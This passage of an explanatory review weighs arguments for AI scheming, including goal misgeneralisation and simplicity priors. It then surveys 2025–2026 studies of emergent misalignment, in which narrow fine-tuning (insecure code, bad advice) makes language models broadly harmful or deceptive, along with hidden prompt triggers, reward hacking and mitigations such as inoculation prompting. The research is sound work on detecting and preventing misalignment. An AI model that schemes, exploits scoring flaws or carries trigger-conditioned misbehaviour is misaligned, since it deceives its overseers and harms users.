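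Even if goals are only patterns in behaviour, the same behaviour in training can fit more than one goal. Belrose and Pope discuss the philosopher Jerry Fodor's example of a frog that snaps at flies. In a pond where the small black dots are nearly all flies, "snap at flies" and "snap at black dots" describe the same behaviour. Belrose and Pope reply that selection only has to produce the right behaviour in the situations a system is likely to meet. That is enough for a frog that stays in its pond, but developers use AI systems in situations absent from training.

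Known failures don't establish scheming either. The CoinRun agent learned an unintended rule, but it had no plan to gain power, and it ran past the coin at the first opportunity. Scheming also requires a long-term goal, an understanding of training, and a good reason to expect that cooperating now will help achieve that goal later. Evidence that networks often learn unintended rules supports a broader concern about unintended goals much more than it supports Carlsmith's 25% estimate for scheming.

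### How much simpler a schemer's goal could be

Another argument for expecting scheming relies on simplicity. Since many goals can motivate a schemer, training could produce one with a very simple goal, whereas a non-schemer needs one of a few particular goals. Carlsmith thinks that schemers can probably have simpler goals, but that the difference in simplicity is tiny.

Suppose a model with a trillion weights devotes 1% of them to 10,000 concepts as complex as honesty. Each concept then takes about a million weights, or a millionth of the model. A schemer wouldn't save even that many weights, because it can't behave well in training without understanding what its developers want.

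Concepts the model already knows might differ in how many weights it takes to make them into goals. If the model has 2⁵⁰ concepts, 50 bits are enough to pick out any one of them. At one weight per bit, a schemer with the simplest possible goal would need about 50 fewer weights out of a trillion.

How much a 50-bit saving matters depends on how simplicity affects training. Carlsmith thinks it most plausible that simpler goals free up weights the model can use to earn more reward, and 50 weights in a trillion would make almost no difference. But if each extra bit halves a solution's prior probability, as in Hubinger's calculation, a goal that is 50 bits simpler has a prior probability about 10¹⁵ times as high. On that view, 50 bits of extra machinery for scheming would cancel the advantage. The small size of the saving is therefore not enough to dismiss the simplicity argument, but the argument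 can't succeed without an estimate of how many bits the rest of the schemer requires.

Carlsmith raises two further problems. If training strongly favoured the simplest long-term goal regardless of the path it took, a system trained to collect coins might end up with a goal like maximising hydrogen, which seems implausible. Concepts that matter in training may be easier to turn into goals, but that would favour the intended goal too. Strong pressure towards simplicity would also weaken the motive for scheming, because a system has little reason to protect its goal by behaving well if training will keep replacing that goal with a simpler one.

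### Why capabilities might generalise further than values

Carlsmith notes in a footnote that a preference for simplicity may help a system more in learning facts about the world than in learning the intended values. Many real patterns are simple, so a learner that favours simple theories will tend to make accurate predictions in new situations. But unless there are objective moral truths, there are no "true goals" for a simple goal to match in the same way.

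In CoinRun, jumping over obstacles remained useful wherever the coin was, because the game's physics had not changed. But only the reward could determine whether the agent should go to the coin or to the right.

Despite this asymmetry, a simplicity bias can favour the intended goal. Rewards are evidence about what developers want, and the bias helps if the intended goal is the simplest one that fits the rewards. It fails when a simpler goal fits them equally or almost as well.

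Pepin Lehalleur, Hoogland and colleagues (2025), in *You Are What You Eat*, connect this concern with distribution shift. They cite Nate Soares's claim that capabilities generalise further than alignment. They also cite studies in which researchers easily undid a model's safety training, which they take to suggest that such training changes a model only superficially. But they acknowledge that researchers know little about how well different structures inside a model survive different changes in its inputs.

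They mainly argue that training might favour an unintended solution even when the data single out the intended one. Suppose the intended solution has the lowest possible loss but is complex, and a simpler, misaligned solution has a slightly higher loss. A Bayesian learner can then prefer the simpler solution when it has few examples, as in the earlier comparison of two solutions with different learning coefficients. If the loss difference in that comparison were 0.001 instead of 0.01, the learner would switch to the more accurate solution after about 386,000 examples instead of 31,000.

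A goal that leads to bad behaviour only in rare situations adds very little to the average loss, so it could persist for a long time. Pepin Lehalleur and colleagues compare the intended behaviour to thousands of pages of detailed rules, most of which a much simpler heuristic might satisfy. Developers could make the problem worse by compressing a trained model to run on a phone, since compression typically gives up some accuracy for simplicity.

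The misaligned solution in this argument has a higher loss, so it is not strictly consistent with the data, and enough examples would rule it out. They would not rule out a schemer that behaves perfectly in training.

The argument also assumes that gradient descent behaves like a Bayesian learner, which Pepin Lehalleur and colleagues accept is not generally true. As evidence that the two are similar, they cite a 2025 experiment by Carroll and colleagues on transformers that learned to solve regression problems from examples in the prompt. During training, the networks first approached a simpler solution that generalised, then moved to a more complex one that memorised. The experiment therefore supports the proposed mechanism but does not show that the intended solution is usually the complex one.

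## Language models trained on narrow data, 2025 to 2026

Researchers can *fine-tune* a language model, or train a finished model further on a small dataset, to see which of several solutions it learns. Suppose the dataset contains only medical questions with harmful answers. The model could fit it by giving harmful answers only about medicine or by giving harmful answers about everything. Asking the fine-tuned model how to invest savings shows which solution it has learned.

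In the experiments on random networks, the prior measure came from the architecture and the distribution of the weights. Before fine-tuning, a language model has already gone through *pretraining*, in which it learned to predict an enormous amount of text, and usually further training to be helpful and harmless. The resulting weights make some changes in behaviour much easier to learn than others.

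As an analogy, suppose pretraining teaches a model what kinds of author exist, and authors who are reckless about everything are 100 times as common as authors who are reckless only about medicine. If both kinds would write the same medical answers, more of those answers can't change the odds, as in the oatmeal example. This is only an analogy because fine-tuning starts from a single set of weights rather than a probability distribution over many.

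### Insecure code and unrelated questions

Jan Betley and colleagues reported the first result of this kind in 2025. They fine-tuned several models, including OpenAI's GPT-4o, on 6,000 examples in which a user asks for help with code and the assistant supplies insecure code without warning the user. Some of the models then gave harmful answers to questions unrelated to programming, which Betley and colleagues called *emergent misalignment*. *Conditional misalignment* (Dubiński, Betley and colleagues, 2026) reports that these models praised Nazis, lied about facts and gave dangerous medical advice.

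To measure misalignment, the team had another language model score each answer from 0 to 100 for alignment and for coherence. An answer counted as misaligned if it was coherent but scored below 30 for alignment. By this rule, 20% of answers to eight selected questions were misaligned, compared with 6% of answers to 48 questions the team had registered in advance, as Nadaf (2026) notes in *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace*. *Re-Emergent Misalignment* (2025) reports that the effect was strongest in GPT-4o and in Qwen2.5-Coder-32B-Instruct, an open model for programming.

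The team also trained models on two control datasets. One had the same requests with secure code. The other had the same insecure code as the main dataset, but the users asked for it for a legitimate purpose, such as teaching a security class. Neither control produced broad misalignment in the original tests, so learning to write insecure code doesn't by itself explain the effect. Betley and colleagues proposed that the difference lies in the apparent intention, because giving someone flawed code without telling them suggests malice.

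Later tests made this control less convincing for one model. Dubiński and colleagues trained GPT-4.1 on the educational version and found almost no misalignment on the usual questions, but 7.1% of its answers were misaligned when they presented the same questions as material for a class. For GPT-4o the figure was 0.3%.

### Why the general solution wins

Soligo, Turner and colleagues (2026) showed in *Emergent Misalignment Is Easy, Narrow Misalignment Is Hard* that a model can learn only the narrow behaviour, a possibility the results on insecure code had left open. They made new datasets that produced misalignment more consistently and with fewer incoherent answers. Ordinary fine-tuning on these datasets led to general misalignment. To obtain the narrow solution, they added a KL-divergence penalty that grew as the model's predictions outside the training domain moved away from the original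 model's.

The narrow solution is therefore one that the model can represent and gradient descent can reach, but only with help. Soligo and colleagues compared the two solutions in three ways:

- Efficiency is how low the training loss gets for a change to the weights of a given size.
- Stability is how well a solution keeps its low loss when something disturbs it.
- Influence on pretraining data is how much a solution affects predictions on text like the text the model first learned from.

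The general solution was more efficient, more stable and more influential.

This can happen in a model with two adjustable weights, a and b, which both start at zero. Suppose the harmfulness of the model's answers is 3a + b on medical questions and 3a on all other questions. The weight a acts through a feature that the pretrained model uses for every kind of advice, and b acts through a weaker feature specific to medicine. To fit the training data, the model must reach a harmfulness of 10 on medical questions.

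| Solution | a | b | Size of the weight change | Harmfulness on medical questions | Harmfulness elsewhere |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Narrow | 0 | 10 | 10 | 10 | 0 |
| General | 3.33 | 0 | 3.33 | 10 | 10 |
| Gradient descent from zero | 3 | 1 | 3.16 | 10 | 9 |

As in the earlier example with one equation and two unknowns, gradient descent finds the smallest change that fits the data. Here that change makes the model almost as harmful on other questions as on medical ones. The general solution is more efficient in the sense that a weight change of size 3 would produce a harmfulness of 9 through the general feature alone, but only 3 through the medical one. The narrow solution is also more fragile, because a random disturbance equal to 10% of a solution's size changes the medical answers three times as much for the narrow solution as for the general one.

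Penalising harmfulness on other questions moves the result to the narrow solution, where both the training error and the penalty are zero. The result also depends on how strong the model's initial features are. If the medical feature had a strength of 3 and the general one a strength of 1, gradient descent would reach a = 1 and b = 3, and harmfulness on other questions would be only 1.

In the toy model, the narrow solution would survive if the penalty were removed, because it already fits the data exactly. But Soligo and colleagues found that in real models, misalignment spreads again after a little more training without the penalty (cited in Kaczér, Jørgenvåg and colleagues, 2025, *In-Training Defenses Against Emergent Misalignment in Language Models*). A likely reason is that a language model's training loss rarely reaches zero, so gradient descent can keep lowering it by moving towards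 the more efficient solution.

This explanation concerns how far the weights must move from their pretrained values. It doesn't require more weight settings to implement the general solution than the narrow one, and none of the three measures counts those settings. The experiment is good evidence that gradient descent can lead to a broader solution because the weights need to move less to reach it, but it doesn't test the volume hypothesis.

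In a model with 14 billion weights, Nadaf found that the original model's loss curved about seven times as sharply along the directions associated with misalignment as along random ones, and that none of the misalignment directions was unusually flat. These measurements also count against the explanation that general misalignment lies along a flat direction, where the weights could drift almost freely. They are compatible with Soligo and colleagues' explanation, since a small movement along a sharply curved direction can change behaviour a lot.

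Varying the learning rate during training did not lead to a narrow solution either. In *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned a 32-billion-parameter model on risky financial advice, using several schedules for raising and lowering the learning rate in the hope that some would reach a different minimum. No run was much better aligned than another run with the same or higher training loss. In most of their experiments, misalignment rose as the training loss fell. They tested the schedules on only one model and one dataset, but the results suggest that the preference for the general solution doesn't depend on precise training settings.

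### What the model already contains

The toy model assumes that a feature for harmful behaviour exists before fine-tuning. Nadaf looked for one by giving an unmodified model the same answer twice, once with instructions that described the speaker as dangerously reckless and once with instructions that described the speaker as cautious. Because the answer was identical, the difference in the model's internal activity came only from the description of the speaker.

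Nadaf repeated this in four unrelated domains and found that the main directions of difference overlapped by 51%, compared with less than 0.1% for random directions. Adding the shared directions to the model's activity, without fine-tuning, made up to 45.4% of its answers misaligned, while random additions of the same size had no such effect.

*Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features* (2026) reports similar results for individual features in four open models. Strengthening a single feature in an aligned model produced misalignment rates of up to 62%, compared with 35% from fine-tuning. Steering in the other direction reduced the rate in misaligned models to about 1%.

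Both studies support the view that fine-tuning mostly strengthens something the model already has. The second study argues that if such features exist before the harmful fine-tuning, they must come from pretraining. This does not follow for models also trained to be helpful and harmless, because the features could have formed during that training. Nadaf studied such a model and left the origin of the features open.

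Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues compared fine-tuned models with models that had only been pretrained. The two groups' harmlessness scores on 1,414 everyday questions had an average correlation of 0.30. A fine-tuned model is thus somewhat more likely to answer a question badly if the pretrained model does, but most of the variation has other sources. The same starting model also showed different patterns of misalignment after training on different datasets, so pretraining alone doesn't determine the outcome.

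### Explaining the bad behaviour away

Tan, Woodruff and colleagues (2025), in *Inoculation Prompting*, tried to change which solution a model learns by asking for the unwanted trait during training. In one experiment, every training answer was in Spanish and capital letters. They added the instruction "You always speak in Spanish" to each example, fine-tuned GPT-4.1, and tested it without the instruction. The model answered in English but still often used capitals.

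They suggest that the instruction makes the Spanish unsurprising, so training changes the weights less. Suppose an instruction in the toy model already raises the harmfulness of medical answers to 8. Training then only has to add the remaining 2, and gradient descent reaches a = 0.6 and b = 0.2. When the instruction is removed after training, harmfulness on other questions is 1.8, compared with 9 if the model had been trained without it.

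The instruction "You are a malicious, evil assistant" greatly reduced emergent misalignment from three datasets: insecure code, answers that exploit flaws in how a task is scored, and unpopular tastes in art and music. The meaning of the instruction mattered, since another instruction that described the flaws in the code also worked, but a similar one that didn't mention them failed.

In the toy model, medical harmfulness without the instruction would also fall to 2, so the narrow behaviour would disappear along with the broad one. Tan and colleagues found that their models kept the narrow behaviour, perhaps because the instruction described general malice rather than the specific task. Kaczér and colleagues found that inoculation did weaken the narrow behaviour. Inoculation also worked less well in a model with 7 billion weights than in one with 32 billion.

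The largest reported test of the method was in Anthropic's production reinforcement learning, where MacDiarmid and colleagues used it on models that had learned to exploit flaws in the scoring of their tasks. *Inoculation Adapters* (Riché, Tan and colleagues, 2026) reports that it reduced the resulting misalignment by 75–90%. Reinforcement learning carries a risk that training on fixed answers does not. The model learns from behaviour it generates, so an instruction to behave badly can make it try more bad strategies. In Kaczér and colleagues' reinforcement learning experiments, adding an evil trait could stop a model from learning its task at all.

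Inoculated data fit another unintended solution, which is to behave badly whenever the prompt resembles the training prompt. Dubiński and colleagues tested this with a dataset that led GPT-4.1 to call itself Hitler in 31% of answers to a question about its name. After inoculation, seven of ten models did so at most 1% of the time when given no special instruction. With the inoculation prompt, the rate in those seven was nearly 100%. Instructions that meant the opposite of the inoculation prompt also brought the behaviour back in some of them.

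Inoculation prompts triggered misalignment less often when the model had written the training answers itself. After GPT-4.1 was trained on deliberately false answers to trivia questions, repeating the inoculation prompt produced 11.6% misaligned answers if the training answers were its own and 21.6% if they came from another model. When it had trained on its own answers, prompts that only resembled the original no longer triggered misalignment. Including written reasoning in the training data also reduced the problem but did not eliminate it.

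*Hidden-State Similarity Predicts Re-Elicitation After Inoculation Prompting* (2026) found that the best predictor of whether a prompt would bring a behaviour back was how closely its effect on the model's internal activity matched that of the training prompt. Similarity of wording doesn't fully predict this. The finding is a correlation and covers two behaviours in two sizes of one family of models, but it suggests how a developer could search for dangerous prompts that look harmless.

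### Broader training data

Another approach is to add examples that the general solution gets wrong. If the dataset also contains good answers about finance, a model that gives harmful answers about everything no longer fits the data. Kaczér and colleagues mixed ordinary helpful examples into four harmful datasets. Randomly chosen examples reduced misalignment only moderately and made answers less coherent.

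Choosing the examples carefully gave the best overall results of the methods the researchers compared. For each candidate, they measured how well an aligned model and several misaligned models predicted the answer, and kept the candidates whose answers the misaligned models predicted much less well. They also removed refusals, which would otherwise have dominated the selection. With this method, models could still learn harmless tasks and the narrow behaviour.

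However, a mixed dataset fits a conditional solution as well. Dubiński and colleagues mixed insecure code with ordinary helpful conversations and tested the models with and without an instruction to format answers like code:

| Model and share of insecure code | Misaligned answers, usual questions | Misaligned answers, code format |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o, 20% | under 0.4% | 22.3% |
| GPT-4o, 90% | under 0.4% | 25.0% |
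| GPT-4.1, 20% | under 2.1% | 31.2% |
| GPT-4.1, 90% | under 2.1% | 43.3% |

Replacing only a tenth of the insecure code with helpful conversations made GPT-4o look safe on the usual questions. The model had learned to tell coding contexts from conversations, which fits the mixed data better than being harmful everywhere. But its behaviour was still broader than the data required, because it also gave harmful answers to questions that were in code format but did not ask for code.

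A topic can also trigger misaligned answers. GPT-4o was trained on a dataset in which a fifth of the recipes were for fish and contained poison. It gave no misaligned answers to the usual questions, but it gave them 8.7% of the time to a user who was bored on a fishing trip.

A GPT-4o model trained on insecure code and then on 10,000 helpful conversations gave misaligned answers to only 0.41% of questions in code format. That is far below the rates for mixed training, though a model that never saw the insecure code gave no misaligned answers.

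Kaczér and colleagues measured broad misalignment with general questions, which would not reveal misalignment that appears only in contexts like those in training. Their selected examples may rule out this conditional misalignment better than random examples do, but testing this would require prompts that resemble the harmful data.

### Removing a concept or limiting change

Developers can also try to make the general solution unavailable. *Concept ablation fine-tuning* finds the directions in a model's internal activity that represent an unwanted concept, then removes activity along those directions throughout training, so the model can't lower its loss by using the concept.

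Nadaf removed the shared directions for reckless speakers, and misaligned answers fell from 27.7% to zero. Removing the same number of random directions changed nothing. This shows that the shared directions were necessary for misalignment in this model. But the model also failed to learn the narrow behaviour, so the result doesn't show that training switches to the narrow solution once the general one is gone.

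The effect also depends on where and how the removal is done. Applying the same removal to the weight updates instead of the activity left misalignment at about 27%. Editing the weights after training didn't work either, and in one case the model rebuilt nearly all of what Nadaf had removed.

The KL penalty that Soligo and colleagues used has a similar drawback if applied too broadly. Kaczér and colleagues applied it to the training data itself, so it also penalised the changes needed to learn the task. The penalty prevented broad misalignment, but it also blocked the narrow behaviour and slowed learning on an arithmetic task that differed from what the model already did.

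*Subliminal Learning as Trait-Direction Drift* (2026) gives figures for this trade-off in a related setting, where a model picks up a trait from another model's outputs even though they don't mention it:

| Method | Misaligned answers | Accuracy on the task |
|---|---|---|
| No penalty | 29.6% | 99.9% |
| KL penalty, strength 1 | 20.1% | 96.4% |
| KL penalty, strength 2 | 9.9% | 91.1% |
| KL penalty, strength 5 | 3.6% | 87.6% |
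| Penalty on one direction | 6.5% | 99.9% |

The last method penalises only movement along a direction associated with the trait, and only when it leaves a tolerated range. It avoids most of the downside but requires developers to know the trait in advance. Its results also varied considerably, with a standard deviation of about 5 percentage points.

Riché and colleagues object to tests in which a model should learn to give harmful medical advice without becoming misaligned in general. A method can pass such a test by preventing all generalisation, which developers rarely want. In their nine experiments, models had to generalise a wanted trait, such as answering in French, while ignoring an unwanted one. The KL penalty did worst overall, and concept ablation did worse than inoculation prompting and several related methods.

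They also proposed inoculating a model with extra weights instead of a prompt. The method trains a small set of these weights on the unwanted trait, holds them fixed while the model learns the task, and then discards them. This worked for traits that a prompt could not bring out, such as a new cipher, and left fewer hidden triggers than inoculation prompting. But the version that suppressed the unwanted trait most strongly also kept less of the wanted trait, and the results are too uncertain to show how much better the method is.

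### Forecasting what a model will learn

Soligo and colleagues cite a pre-registered survey in which experts failed to predict emergent misalignment. Researchers have since looked for signals that would let them predict it before training or early in training.

Nadaf measured how the first step of fine-tuning would change the probability of misaligned answers relative to aligned ones. Across groups of questions, this initial change had a correlation of 0.77 to 0.80 with the change after further training. But most of the correlation arose because some questions are easier to shift than others, whatever the dataset. The first step on insecure code pushed harder towards misalignment than the first step on the same code with an educational purpose, but the difference was only about 7% of the push they had in common.

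Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues used the model's internal activity before any harmful training to predict scores for individual questions after fine-tuning. Their predictions accounted for between 20% and 50% of the variation in those scores. Like Nadaf's measurement, these predictions are more useful for identifying vulnerable questions than for judging whether a new dataset is dangerous.

A developer who wants to fix a dataset needs to know which examples cause the problem. Paulo, Jaburi and colleagues (2026), in *The Unequal Influence of Bad Advice*, estimated this by comparing the effect of each training example on the weights with the change that would make misaligned answers more likely. They then removed examples and retrained the model to check the estimates. A model with 7 billion weights, trained on 5,900 examples of bad career advice, gave about 45% misaligned answers. The effects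 of changing the dataset were as follows:

| Examples removed | Misaligned answers after retraining |
|---|---|
| None | about 45% |
| Random 20% | about 45% |
| Most influential 20% | about 40% |
| Least influential 20% | almost 55% |

Removing a fifth of the harmful advice could make the model worse. Training on only 5% of the examples still caused broad misalignment, at rates between about 20% and 60% depending on which examples Paulo and colleagues chose.

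The most influential examples differed between models. Scores from one model still helped filter another model's data, but less than that model's own scores did. Calculating the scores requires a model that has already become misaligned, so they aren't strictly a forecast. A general classifier of harmful text, which doesn't require such a model, identified some of the influential examples but usually did worse.

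### Whether the measurements are reliable

Models trained on some harmless datasets also give misaligned answers. *Anthropomorphic Misalignment Research Needs Stronger Evidence* (2026) reports misalignment rates of 5.9% after training on unusual aesthetic preferences and 4.5% after training on crude toilet humour. Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues found some broad misalignment after training on the highest-rated answers from an online chemistry forum, though less than after training on the lowest-rated ones. A rate of 5% is therefore weak evidence that a model has learned malice from its data.

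*Re-Emergent Misalignment* proposes that narrow fine-tuning erodes earlier safety training. This would explain why harmless data can have an effect, but it explains less well why good and bad answers to the same questions usually have such different effects. Erosion could contribute alongside another process, and their shares could differ between models.

Small models don't always reproduce the original pattern. In Nadaf's experiments, models trained on insecure code gave misaligned answers 1.8% to 5.2% of the time, compared with 4.5% to 8.0% for models trained on the educational version. If the difference is real, it is the reverse of what Betley and colleagues found. The results on bad advice are stronger, so they are a better basis for conclusions about which solutions gradient descent tends to find.

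An apparent recovery can also come from a superficial feature of the data. In *An Emergent Mirage*, Rao, Gong and colleagues (2026) trained a model on risky financial advice and then on safe advice. Misalignment fell sharply after only 40 safe examples, and the model seemed to resist becoming misaligned again. But the safe answers were much longer than the risky ones, and after Rao and colleagues made the lengths similar, they could make the model misaligned again. They also found that a sudden turn in the direction of the weight changes, which earlier work had linked to the start of misalignment, did not consistently accompany changes in behaviour.

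*Not All Misalignment Is Alike* (Domingues, Akhtar and colleagues, 2026) is the most systematic comparison so far. They fine-tuned eight open models on 13 datasets and used 3,202 test items to measure eight kinds of bad behaviour, including deception, discrimination and dangerous advice. They excluded items from the training domain and separately measured whether a model had become less capable. For 12 of the datasets, they also trained control models on the same prompts with good answers, which showed almost no increase in bad behaviour. This supports the basic finding, although they trained each model only once on each dataset.

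Domingues and colleagues found that models with nearly the same overall rate of misalignment could behave badly in very different ways. But Soligo and colleagues found that models trained on different harmful datasets converged on the same internal direction for general misalignment. These findings can both be true if the datasets strengthen a shared tendency but each also produces its own habits. How broadly a model generalises can then differ between kinds of behaviour, so the choice is not simply between one narrow solution and one general one.
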